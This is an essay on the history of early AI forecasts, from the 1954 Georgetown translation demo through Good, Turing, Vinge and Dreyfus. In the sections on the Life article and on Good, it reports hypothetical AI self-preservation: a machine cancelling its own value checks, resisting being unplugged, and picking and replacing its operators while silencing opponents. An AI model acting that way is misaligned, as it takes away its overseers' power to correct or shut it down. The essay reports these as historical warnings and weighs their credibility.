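In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and its makers had chosen the sentences to suit it. Léon Dostert, the linguist who led Georgetown's side of the project, predicted that in five years, perhaps three, machine translation might well be an accomplished fact for important subjects in several languages.

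This was a hedged forecast of a limited ability, but it still failed. A programmer can settle in advance what each of 250 words will mean, but many words in a scientific journal have several meanings, and the right choice often depends on what the text is about. Twelve years after the demonstration, the American committee on machine translation found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

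Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist whose laboratory received money from the US Navy, developed the perceptron, a simple network of artificial neurons that changed the strength of its connections when it gave a wrong answer. At a Navy press demonstration in July 1958, a version simulated on an ordinary computer learned to tell left from right after about fifty attempts. The *New York Times* reported the next day that the Navy expected the machine eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious.

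The reporter attributed that list to the Navy, though people often attribute it to Rosenblatt. Rosenblatt himself reportedly said that such machines were possible in principle. Nobody set a date for walking or consciousness, but the Navy said that its first perceptron, which it expected in about a year, would be able to read and write. The machine that Rosenblatt's team built could learn to recognise simple shapes and letters, which is well short of reading.

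Rosenblatt's method was a rival to symbolic AI. Someone who discounted all talk of thinking machines because of the 1958 headlines would have been judging Simon's expectations for symbolic AI by the Navy's expectations for a different technology.

### The article in *Life*

The most extreme forecast attributed to a founder of AI appeared on 20 November 1970 in *Life*, an American picture magazine that sold millions of copies a week. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) described a visit to the Stanford Research Institute, where Charles Rosen, Nils Nilsson and Bert Raphael had built a robot called Shakey. It was a box on wheels with a camera, a range-finder and touch sensors, controlled by a computer in another room.

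The trade magazine Electronics (1967) had described the same project soberly three years earlier, as a research platform that would combine existing techniques in one system. It also reported that Minsky and the other pioneers generally avoided the word "robot" because it made people think of sensational science fiction.

Darrach had no such worries. In his opening scene, a scientist types an order for a robot to push a block off a platform. The robot rolls down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looking into each room until it finds the platform in the fourth. It can't climb up, so it fetches a ramp, nudges it into place, drives up and pushes the block off. Darrach wrote that he got gooseflesh when he realised the machine was thinking the same thing he was.

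Darrach then quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would begin to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". When Darrach checked this with other AI researchers, many thought the timetable a little wishful. "Give us 15 years" was a common remark, he reported, but they all agreed that the machine would come.

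Much of the rest of Darrach's article is about losing control. According to Darrach, Minsky and his colleagues at MIT reasoned that a computer able to program computers would soon lead to one that could design a better computer, and so on without limit. "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control", he quoted Minsky as saying. People could program a supercomputer to test its decisions for their value to human beings, but a machine that writes its own programs could, without any malice, write one that cancelled the test.

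Darrach asked why people couldn't just unplug the machine. Minsky reportedly answered that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defences is like cutting off the country's food, and that the Russians, who were three years behind, would then have America at their mercy. He is also reported to have said that if the computers got control, people might never get it back, and that with luck the machines might "keep us as pets". Minsky said he had repeatedly warned the Pentagon that this was "very dangerous country".

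Darrach also reported, in one short paragraph, that many computer scientists thought people who talked about computer autonomy were "indulging in a lot of cybernetic hoopla". He described most of these skeptics as engineers who were preoccupied with hardware. Other experts doubted that circuits would ever reproduce the finer workings of the mind, but still expected machines to become autonomous and to affect society immensely.

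Minsky denied the forecast as soon as he saw it in print. The historians Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, both quoted by Muehlhauser, report that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal. Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". He also said that Darrach never saw the robot do anything, because the laboratory was changing computers throughout his visit.

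The article has mistakes that anyone can check. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot, with the right equipment and some basic instructions, could roam the moon for months without a signal from Earth and lay planks across crevices. Crevier says it could barely manage a straight corridor. *Nils Nilsson, pioneer in robotics and artificial intelligence, dies at 86*, from Stanford News, may describe Shakey more fairly. It says the robot could find its way around a room full of large objects while a person typed in instructions.

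At least some of Darrach's account had a basis in fact. Shakey had pushed a ramp to a platform and knocked off a box in October 1969, so Darrach may have written up an old demonstration as if he had watched it. One of the Minsky quotations also sounds like Minsky. Darrach quotes him calling the brain "a computer that happens to be made out of meat", and in George Johnson's book *Machinery of the Mind* he calls it a "meat machine".

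Counting "three to eight years" as Minsky's forecast would still be unwise. He had a motive to deny it, since it made him look foolish, but he denied it at once rather than after the eight years had run out. Raphael, who worked at a different laboratory, supported the general complaint. Only three years earlier, Minsky had said the same achievement was a generation away. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up" and said he had shared McCarthy's wide range at the time. His claim about the range may be hindsight, because Muehlhauser could find no record of McCarthy giving such a range before 1977.

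The same doubt applies to the warnings. McCorduck says Minsky denied "quotations", in the plural, and Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal, so it is hard to know whether Minsky also disowned the remarks about losing control. *American Heritage* quotes him as saying in the 1960s that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets", which is gloomier than the line in *Life*. Perhaps he made the joke more than once, or the line changed as people repeated it.

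The article is much better evidence of what the public heard than of what Minsky said. Readers of *Life* saw a timetable and a warning in the same few pages, both attributed to Minsky, and few of them can have seen the denial. If they later laughed at the timetable, they had an obvious reason to laugh at the warning too, whether or not Minsky had said either.

Darrach's report of "hoopla" deserves some trust because it weakened the story he wanted to tell. His claim that AI researchers all agreed the machine was coming deserves less trust, since it helped that story. In a survey two years later, only about a quarter of computer scientists in or near the field expected human-level machines within twenty years.

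Darrach attributed the skeptics' attitude to the kind of work they did and didn't mention failed forecasts. Such failures don't seem to have troubled him. He praised Simon without mentioning that Simon's own deadline for a computer chess champion had passed in 1967, and he predicted that the chess program Mac Hack would "master the masters" in four or five years.

### People who were not persuaded

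Some well-informed people had doubted the founders long before that. In 1961 John Pierce, executive director of research at Bell Labs, gave a lecture on what computers could and couldn't do, which he began by saying he was no expert on them. McCarthy told him from the audience that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it considered only present machines and outdated practices. Pierce said he was "not at all converted" and answered him point by point.

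Minsky then said it was still possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6, a phone released in 2015, is about 2.9 million times faster than a 704. Minsky also offered to bet that the 704 could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait ..."

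Pierce complained that AI researchers would not give him a date, whereas later critics complained that they had missed their dates. He thought it "good clean fun" to talk about future things that nobody can prove will not happen, but he could not base a decision on such talk. McCarthy and Minsky had failed to convince him, and he went on to chair the 1966 committee whose report largely ended American funding for machine translation.

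Pierce's view was fairly moderate. Claude Shannon, on the same panel, described a chart on which the mathematician Edward Moore had arranged computer scientists by how strongly they believed that machines think. It ran from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules to those who saw them as already close to thinking. Moore had put Shannon slightly towards the believers, and Shannon put Pierce close to the middle.

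In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) expected machines to outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking in the distant future, and was happy to concede the point to avoid arguing with AI enthusiasts. He was interested in the time before that, when people and computers would think together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. That left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added, "The 15 may be 10 or 500".

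About two years later, Licklider was running the ARPA office that paid for much of American AI research, and he gave generously to MIT. He was willing to fund AI while thinking that human-level machines might be five centuries away. Haigh's argument that the field depended on persuading sponsors that spectacular success was close doesn't fit him very well, though it may be right in general.

His own dated forecast was more accurate than Simon's. He thought it reasonable to envision, in ten or fifteen years, a network of computer centres that people could use over communication lines, and ARPA's network linked its first computers in 1969. Claims about general intelligence kept failing, but Haigh says that computers eventually met and then exceeded that era's over-optimistic predictions about graphics, databases and communication.

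### How typical the famous forecasts were

According to Muehlhauser, the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon human-level machines would come. In a collection of 65 forecasts by individuals, he found only five made before 1971 by the earliest AI scientists. Five forecasts are too few to show what the field as a whole believed.

It is hard to tell why the other papers don't predict when intelligent machines will arrive. Muehlhauser suggests that doubters may have had less reason to write about the subject. That seems likely, since someone who thought such machines were a century away had no need to say so in a paper about checkers. But an optimist might also have left out the date, because journals don't usually require one or because everyone in the laboratory took it for granted.

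Later writers have made the sample of early forecasts less representative by mostly repeating those that were bold, wrong and specific about timing, because these make good anecdotes. Many articles quote Simon's forecast of twenty years, but few mention Licklider's, from the same year, which gave a range of "10 or 500" years.

The famous forecasts are, however, fairly representative of what the field's leaders predicted. An official or journalist in the 1960s who wanted an expert opinion would naturally have asked Simon, Newell, Minsky or McCarthy, and would probably have got an optimistic answer.

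Muehlhauser tried to imagine himself in that position. He thinks he might well have believed people like Simon and Minsky if he had studied the question for fewer than fifteen hours, mostly by talking to them. With more than forty hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He made this guess in 2016, knowing how things had turned out, but anyone who looked at the time could have found the doubts in print.

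## Did the people who warned about superhuman machines make the same failed forecasts?

One of them did. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published four forecasts of superhuman machines between 1959 and 1970, and the dates he gave have passed. The same papers contain some of the earliest serious discussion of whether people could control such machines, so people who distrust his warnings can cite his own failed forecasts.

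The link between warnings and failed forecasts is weaker for other people. Simon said in 1957 that people would have to consider their role once machines outstripped them, but he didn't present this as a danger. The warnings attributed to Minsky in *Life* may not be his. Turing and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines without saying when superhuman ones would arrive. Vernor Vinge, who warned in 1993, gave a range of years that hasn't ended yet.

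### The intelligence explosion

The best-known version of Good's argument is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can, by definition, far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
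4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step is uncertain because Good's definition guarantees that the machine designs better than people do, but not that it can design something better than itself. The fourth step also requires that the improvements not shrink too quickly. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, the first new design adds 50 points, and each later one adds half as many as the one before. The scores never reach 200. If each design is instead 50% better than the one before, the tenth new design scores over 5,700. Machines design better machines in both cases, but only the second is an explosion, and we can't tell from Good's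 definition which to expect.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good allowed that machines might reach a limit and turn out to be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, translating, and writing rather uninspired music and poetry, but he thought it "odds on" that no such limit existed. An editor's note at the end of the essay adds that some problems, such as psychical research, might defeat even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time.

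He also needed a reason to think that anyone would build the first ultraintelligent machine. His 1962 argument starts from evolution, which took billions of years to produce a human baby, though human forms existed for only about a million of them. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a baby would cost many times more than the lizard machine, but one with the potential of the baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

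Good expected little delay between human-level and ultraintelligent machines. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied in 1965 that if people could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. He offered no evidence for the figure, but his general point was reasonable, since there is no obvious reason why machine intelligence should stop at the human level.

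### The condition that the machine be docile

Good was less gloomy than writers sometimes make him sound when they quote his line about the last invention. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He then estimated the machine's value by comparing it with the economist John Maynard Keynes, whom somebody had valued at £100,000 million or more. The machine might be worth a million Keyneses, Good wrote, "although the sign is uncertain". He thought it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but might also make humans redundant.

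The uncertain sign is a bigger problem than the joke suggests. Good argued that a prize this large would justify spending a thousandth of a Keynes (£100 million) on even a tiny chance of success. That argument works if success is good for people, but if success might be an equally large disaster, the same arithmetic could justify spending the money to prevent it.

The docility condition is therefore very important, and in 1965 Good did not explain how to meet it. He said people would learn how to control the machine by asking it. They would have reason to trust its answer only if it were already docile, in which case the answer might help them control its successors.

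Good discussed control in other papers too. Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about the danger, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), quotes his 1959 view that the intelligence explosion would lead either to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". Good thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1962 he was more cheerful. He wanted the United Nations to control a single machine, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he supposed the two machines would hold a summit conference and decide to merge.

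By 1970, Good was taking the danger more seriously. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good 1970) proposed an association to deal with it. In a passage that lukeprog reprints, Good also explained why people might be unable to switch the machine off. The machine could recommend its own operators, ensure they were well paid, and choose older men who did not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the machines' motivation, as they should with politicians.

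### Good's moving dates

Good gave his first date in a lecture at IBM's research laboratory, published as Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Muehlhauser quotes him as forecasting that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a central date of 1979 and a range from about 1972 to 1989. The estimate applied only if such a brain was built within a hundred years. Good thought this more likely than not, and that weaker claim remains open until 2059.

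In 1962 he guessed 1978 and put the cost at about $500 million (10^8.7 dollars), give or take a factor of ten. He said his expectations might be wrong.

Good gave a much looser date in the 1965 paper, where he thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. This is consistent with his guess of 1978, and he had finished a first draft of the paper by April 1963, so it could be the same forecast, worded more cautiously. But he also wrote that what people and computers achieved together by about 1980 would probably encourage large grants for further work. If he expected those grants only after 1980, he can no longer have expected the machine in 1978.

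In 1970 Good moved his date for the machine to about 1994, plus or minus ten years. He had put it about twenty years away in 1959, and eleven years later he put it about twenty-four years away. His forecasts are a clear example of the receding predictions that skeptics complain about.

It would be unfair to count Good's four forecasts as separate failures, since they were all about much the same machine and all failed because it had not been built. The 1965 forecast is also weak evidence against him by itself, because a person who calls something "more probable than not" may expect to be wrong almost half the time. By 2005, though, all his date ranges had passed, and readers had good reason to ignore him on timing.

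The case for ignoring I. J. Good's warning about danger was much weaker than the case for ignoring his forecast of when the machines would arrive. He wrote in 1970 that even if the chance of an early ultraintelligent machine was small, the consequences would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too early to consider them. The only part of his warning tied to a date was his hope that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. His argument about the off switch applies equally whether the machine is built in 1994 or 2094.

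Good also favored a different technology from Simon and Newell, so the disappointments of symbolic AI were weak evidence against his approach. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, with many parts working at once. It would handle ordinary language well, and people would train it partly by reward and punishment, much as they teach a child. His description of how AI would develop has proved far more accurate than his dates, although he also suggested connecting the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters.

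### Warnings without a date

Turing's 1951 warning came before the Dartmouth workshop and all of the famous forecasts. The encyclopedia article *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* quotes its opening, in which Turing asks his audience to assume "for the sake of argument" that intelligent machines are possible. If they were, he says, the machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. They would probably not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers", and at some stage people should expect them to take control.

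Turing claimed that machines would overtake people quickly once they had started to think, but he didn't say when they would start. The year before, in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, he had forecast that in about fifty years a computer would be able to pass for a person with at least 30% of ordinary questioners in five minutes of typed conversation. No program could do this reliably in 2000. So Turing also missed a date, but that forecast was in a different text and was about imitating people, not surpassing them.

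In *Science* in 1960, Wiener argued that machines can be dangerous because they can go beyond some of their designers' limits. His example was a checkers program that had learned to beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel. Wiener also warned that a machine might act too fast for people to interrupt it, so they would need to be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted. A mistake about that purpose can be dangerous even if the machine is superhuman only in speed, so Wiener's warning didn't depend on when anyone would build an ultraintelligent one, and he gave no date for that.

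Other undated warnings had smaller audiences. In 1966 a writer named Cade, quoted by lukeprog, argued that a government could get good advice from a superhuman machine only by giving it unrestricted information, which would amount to handing it control of the country. But a country that refused, Cade warned, could be dominated by one that had accepted. Cade placed this dilemma in the "foreseeable future", which is too vague to check. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's claim that survival depends on building the machine early, but softened it to "may depend" and added that the machine might instead take over.

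### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer. In March 1993 he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." He thought humans might go extinct, and that other outcomes might be even worse.

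The abstract of Vinge's 1993 essay gave a forecast of thirty years, so someone who read only the abstract could conclude that it failed in 2023. Vinge was more exact in the body of the essay, where he wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. No superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005, and the forecast has until the end of 2030 to come true. In notes he added in 2003, printed in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, he wrote that he still thought the range reasonable.

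Vinge gave the range because Charles Platt, another science-fiction writer, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge did not defend the enthusiasts, but he kept his date. He stated it in specific years so that other people could check it, since anyone could repeat his original phrase every decade.

Vinge based his date mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had thought that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain, which would mean between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought that single neurons might do far more computing than people assumed, in which case the brain could be ten billion times as powerful as the computers of the time. Vinge accepted that the minority might be right. In that case, he said, hardware progress would level off in the early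 2000s and nothing would "wake up". He also expected critics of machine intelligence to have "good press" for a while yet, because machines would look unimpressive until the hardware was ready.

Vinge complained that Good had foreseen runaway machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. This is a fair criticism of the 1965 paper, which Vinge quoted, but not of what Good wrote in 1959 and 1970.

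Forecasting and warning overlapped more in the 1990s than in the 1960s. Muehlhauser traces 18 of the 65 forecasts in his collection to a fairly tight-knit group of futurists who met on internet mailing lists. Some of the ideas that Bostrom and others later developed into warnings came out of the same discussions. One of those futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Singularity Institute. Where Vinge had given dates, the institute said it did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur. It also suspected that AI would need new insights into software, which faster hardware alone would not supply.

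### What the dates make it possible to test

| Who | Year | Warning | Date offered | Has it passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1951 | Machines would at some stage take control | None | – |
| Good | 1959 | Machines could bring Utopia or exterminate people | About 1979 (1972–1989) | Yes |
| Wiener | 1960 | A fast machine might pursue a purpose people did not really want | None | – |
| Good | 1962 | Rival machines might come into conflict | 1978 | Yes |
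| Good | 1965 | People might become redundant | Probably by the end of 2000 | Yes |
| Cade | 1966 | Countries would have to give control to machines or be dominated | None | – |
| Good | 1970 | A machine could stop people from switching it off | About 1994 (1984–2004) | Yes |
| Vinge | 1993 | The human era would end, perhaps in extinction | 2005–2030 | No |

If missed dates alone damaged the credibility of these warnings, people should have treated Turing's and Wiener's undated warnings with more respect than Good's, or at least dismissed them for other reasons. Good's reputation should also have suffered as his dates passed, so that a reviewer in 2005 would be harder on his argument than a reviewer in 1965.

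The comparison between authors is rough because their warnings differ in more than their dates. Turing and Wiener, for example, were far more famous than Cade. Until the date in a warning passes, it may also help the warning by giving people a reason to act. Pierce refused to take the AI researchers of 1961 seriously partly because they wouldn't say how long he had to wait, and an undated warning is open to the same objection.

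If warnings with and without dates fared equally badly, the result would be harder to interpret. Audiences might have held the founders' failures against everyone who mentioned superhuman machines, whether or not they gave a date, which is the credibility discount in its broadest form. Or they might never have cared about the dates and thought the whole idea belonged in science fiction. In 1965, before any of his own deadlines or Simon's deadline for chess had passed, Good was already remarking that people seldom discussed the intelligence explosion outside science fiction.

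## What did Dreyfus and other early critics get right and wrong?

Hubert Dreyfus used the founders' forecasts as evidence against AI before most of their deadlines had passed. He taught philosophy at MIT, and his brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation set up to support the US Air Force. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Hubert through this connection to evaluate Newell and Simon's work. He concluded that the two had shown computers could solve certain kinds of problems, but had gained no insight into intelligence and were on completely the wrong track. RAND issued his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in December 1965. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) extended the argument to later programs.

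### The forecasts as evidence

Dreyfus reprinted Simon's four 1957 predictions near the start of the report. He hoped AI researchers would meet in November 1967, the tenth anniversary, to measure them against reality, but noted in the book that nobody had. He admitted it was too early for a final test but thought it was time to compare the predictions with actual progress. He surveyed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and claimed to find in each "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties".

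One of Dreyfus's examples was the General Problem Solver, which Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote as a successor to the Logic Theorist. The program compared its current state with the goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. It could solve the puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river without anyone being eaten. In 1961 Simon wrote that intuition and judgment were beginning to lose their mystery. Late in 1962 Newell listed the program's problems of organisation and admitted that most were still at least partly unsolved, and in 1967 he and a colleague abandoned the program.

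The pattern fits problem solving and translation well but fits pattern recognition badly, since Dreyfus himself said that field had no simple early successes. He had better evidence there that predicted dates kept moving later. In 1957 one researcher expected that a machine would be able to read a whole page at a glance within about two years. In 1959 the best estimate was five more years. By 1963 an expert expected that, for the foreseeable future, such machines would handle only very uniform material, such as typewritten pages.

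Dreyfus judged the researchers by their own expectations, which was a fair standard, but his inference from their failures is weaker. Near the end of the second part of his report, he wrote that the slowdown and the unfulfilled predictions "suggest the boundary may be near". Twenty pages later, he wrote that the boundary is near and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion". In between, he argued only that a boundary exists, and he had said himself that it might be "near or far off".

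A very hard but solvable problem would also produce slow progress. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist who had become pessimistic about machine translation, raised this possibility in his preface to Dreyfus's book. He otherwise admired the book, and thought that new evidence might someday settle the matter either way.

### The first-step fallacy

In 1963 the AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress in their field as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article that called this mistake the "first-step fallacy". People commit it when they assume that, because a simple program works, the same approach will lead to a useful intelligent machine.

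Suppose, for example, that a translation program replaces each Russian word with an English one and gets four words in five right. Most of the remaining words have several meanings, and a bigger dictionary would add more meanings without giving the program a way to choose among them. The program's makers may therefore overestimate their progress if they consider the work four-fifths done.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, showed in 1960 how hard it can be for a program to choose between a word's meanings. In his example, a boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know that this is a playpen, because a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. Grammar doesn't help, so the program has to know the usual sizes of boxes and pens, and the next sentence it translates may depend on a different fact.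 Bar-Hillel thought it "utterly chimerical" to supply a computer with a universal encyclopedia. He claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out which kind of pen was meant.

Dreyfus assumed his conclusion when he compared early AI work to climbing a tree to reach the moon. We know that climbing a tree won't get us to the moon because we know what will. In 1965 nobody knew what would lead to intelligent machines, so nobody could be sure which early programs were dead ends. The mechanical dictionary turned out to be close to a dead end, but computer chess did not, since the tree search used in early programs was still central to the machine that beat Kasparov.

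### What people could do and programs could not

Dreyfus also had a theory of why the programs stalled. He thought that people avoid the combinatorial explosion by using abilities that the programs lacked:

- **Fringe consciousness.** A chess player in one of Newell and Simon's experiments began by saying that he noticed an undefended rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move, so he can't have found the rook by checking everything. Dreyfus thought that the player was dimly aware of the whole board, and that this awareness drew his attention to the rook. Only then did he start working through possible moves.
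- **Telling the essential from the inessential.** Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned its proofs by ignoring minor details. But they had first sorted its twelve rules of logic into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus objected that the people had done the part that needed insight.
- **Tolerating ambiguity.** "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at a bomb test. People make the meaning just precise enough for what they are doing.

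Dreyfus thought that recognising a complicated pattern takes all three abilities together. A person can recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne by its likeness to a typical one, even if no list of features fits every Cézanne.

Dreyfus argued that adding more rules wouldn't enable a program to pick out the relevant facts. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, its jockey and its past results. Occasionally the important fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A program can't check every fact that might matter, so it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race. A rule for picking the relevant facts would need another rule to say when it applies, and so on.

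Why, then, did researchers stay optimistic? In 1965 Dreyfus blamed the belief that all thinking consists of simple, separate steps. In 1972 he divided this into four assumptions:

1. Biological: the brain works with something like on–off switches.
2. Psychological: the mind applies formal rules to separate pieces of information.
3. Epistemological: people can express all knowledge in formal rules.
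4. Ontological: the world consists of separate facts that make sense independently of one another.

Dreyfus's best evidence concerned the claim that programs model human thought. Newell and Simon had compared the General Problem Solver's steps with the words of a person thinking aloud, and reported five discrepancies. In one, the person went back and corrected an earlier step, and nothing in the program corresponded to this. Dreyfus compared their theory to a law of falling bodies that holds for all but five objects. This is a fair complaint about a theory of human thought, but a machine might do the same tasks in some other way.

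### Did Dreyfus think that AI was impossible?

Dreyfus accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, and that a digital computer with enough memory and time could in principle simulate it. In practice, he said, nobody knew the equations, and solving even the simplest would take far too long. His comparison with alchemy makes a similar point, since the alchemists failed to turn lead into gold but physicists eventually did it by working on the atomic nucleus. Dreyfus expected machines to master the harder kinds of intelligent activity only with "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the brain was the only existing model.

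How much Dreyfus ruled out depends on what he meant by "digital computer". Muehlhauser thinks he used the term loosely to mean a digital computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. That reading fits much of the 1965 report, where nearly all the examples are such programs. It would make Dreyfus's claim fairly modest and largely correct.

Dreyfus made one claim about symbolic programs and a much bolder one about digital computers, and he often moved between them without saying so. In making the bolder claim, he wrote that the digital computer "by definition" lacks tolerance for ambiguity, because it can take in only separate, unambiguous pieces of information. He extended the claim to machines that learn, arguing that a computer could understand ordinary language only if it learned about the world, and that such learning already requires the human abilities that computers lack.

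### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, the second in command of MIT's robot project, answered Dreyfus in January 1968 with a long draft memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". Papert's most important objection was that when one method failed, Dreyfus concluded that no method could work. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking the items one by one. If the list is in alphabetical order, the computer can look in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the item, and repeat. For a million items this takes about 20 steps.

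Papert also thought that Dreyfus held machines to a superhuman standard. A program that ignores the horse's allergy will lose some bets that a well-informed person would win, but so will most people. He argued that introspection can't show people how a machine must work, since it reveals little even about the brain.

Papert was especially hard on Dreyfus's treatment of games. Dreyfus had put checkers among the activities that suit computers and chess among those that mostly don't, partly because, he claimed, a checkers program could explore all possibilities up to twenty moves deep. Papert took seven legal moves as typical of a checkers position and thirty as typical of chess. At seven moves per position, twenty moves of checkers allow 7²⁰, or about 80 quadrillion, lines of play. A computer that checked a million lines a second would need about 2,500 years. The difference between the games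 is one of degree, since a machine that can search six moves deep in chess, counting each player's move separately, can search about ten in checkers.

Papert's reply to the charge of stagnation is less convincing. He compared AI to aviation, where the pioneers built whole aeroplanes and their successors work on specialised problems, which an amateur might mistake for a lack of progress. This is true of aviation, but engineers in a stalled field could say the same. Papert was right, though, that Dreyfus relied almost entirely on early experiments that had appeared in anthologies.

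### The game against Mac Hack

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, the MIT chess program, and Dreyfus lost badly. The AI group of the main American computing society printed the game in its newsletter with a quotation from his 1965 report: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. He had a point, since the sentence was about the programs that existed when he wrote it.

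Papert described the dilemma that Dreyfus's game against Mac Hack created for him. If the program was a significant advance, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary of what machines can do had failed within two years. If it wasn't, because it played only decent tournament chess, then the boundary might lie beyond what most people can do, and it was not delusional to hope for machines with ordinary human competence.

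Dreyfus called himself "a rank amateur", so his loss to Mac Hack was weak evidence about computer chess and almost no evidence about translation or everyday judgment. It didn't show that the program chose its moves as people do, or that a computer would soon be world champion.

Dreyfus did commit himself on the future of chess programs in 1972, when he wrote that Mac Hack seemed to have reached "a point of saturation" and had lost all its tournament games in the past two years. He said this was just what one would expect given the limitations of digital computers. Digital computers kept improving at chess, and one beat the world champion 25 years later. Like Simon, who had extrapolated from a few good years, Dreyfus had judged the future of chess programs from a short run of results.

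### How AI researchers treated him

In 1966 RAND held a meeting of computer scientists to discuss Dreyfus's report, among other things. According to Dreyfus, the transcript includes the words "sinister", "dishonest" and "hilariously funny". When Licklider defended one of Dreyfus's conclusions, that people and computers should work together, Papert protested "vehemently against crediting Dreyfus with any good". Licklider had been recommending that partnership since 1960. Dreyfus later recalled that AI researchers at MIT didn't dare be seen eating lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, who worked there and disagreed with Dreyfus, said this was no way to treat a human being.

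Dreyfus accused Simon and his colleagues of producing "intellectual smog" and of keeping quiet about their chess program's defeats. Papert called the charges against named researchers completely unfounded, and pointed out that Dreyfus had taken many of his examples from difficulties that Newell and Simon had themselves reported, including in Newell's frank 1962 paper.

Later writers have been kinder to Dreyfus. Muehlhauser didn't expect much from a critic who had written his dissertation on Heidegger, but after reading the 1965 report he judged it "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He found that AI researchers had hardly responded to it, and had often misrepresented Dreyfus when they did. He cautioned that he had the benefit of fifty years of hindsight. Haigh concludes in Communications of the ACM that the boosters were wrong, "though their critics were not always right".

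Mortimer Taube, a librarian who published a book against AI in 1961, was right less often. His main argument relied on Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Roughly, the theorem states that any consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Taube concluded that machines can't be intelligent. Muehlhauser, who stopped reading the book after four chapters, replies that if the theorem doesn't prevent a brain from being intelligent, he sees no reason it should prevent a machine. Taube would have had to show that people can do something the theorem rules out for machines. He also argued that translation needs intuition, which he said computers can't have, but he gave little reason for this beyond Gödel's theorem.

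### The critics' claims against current systems

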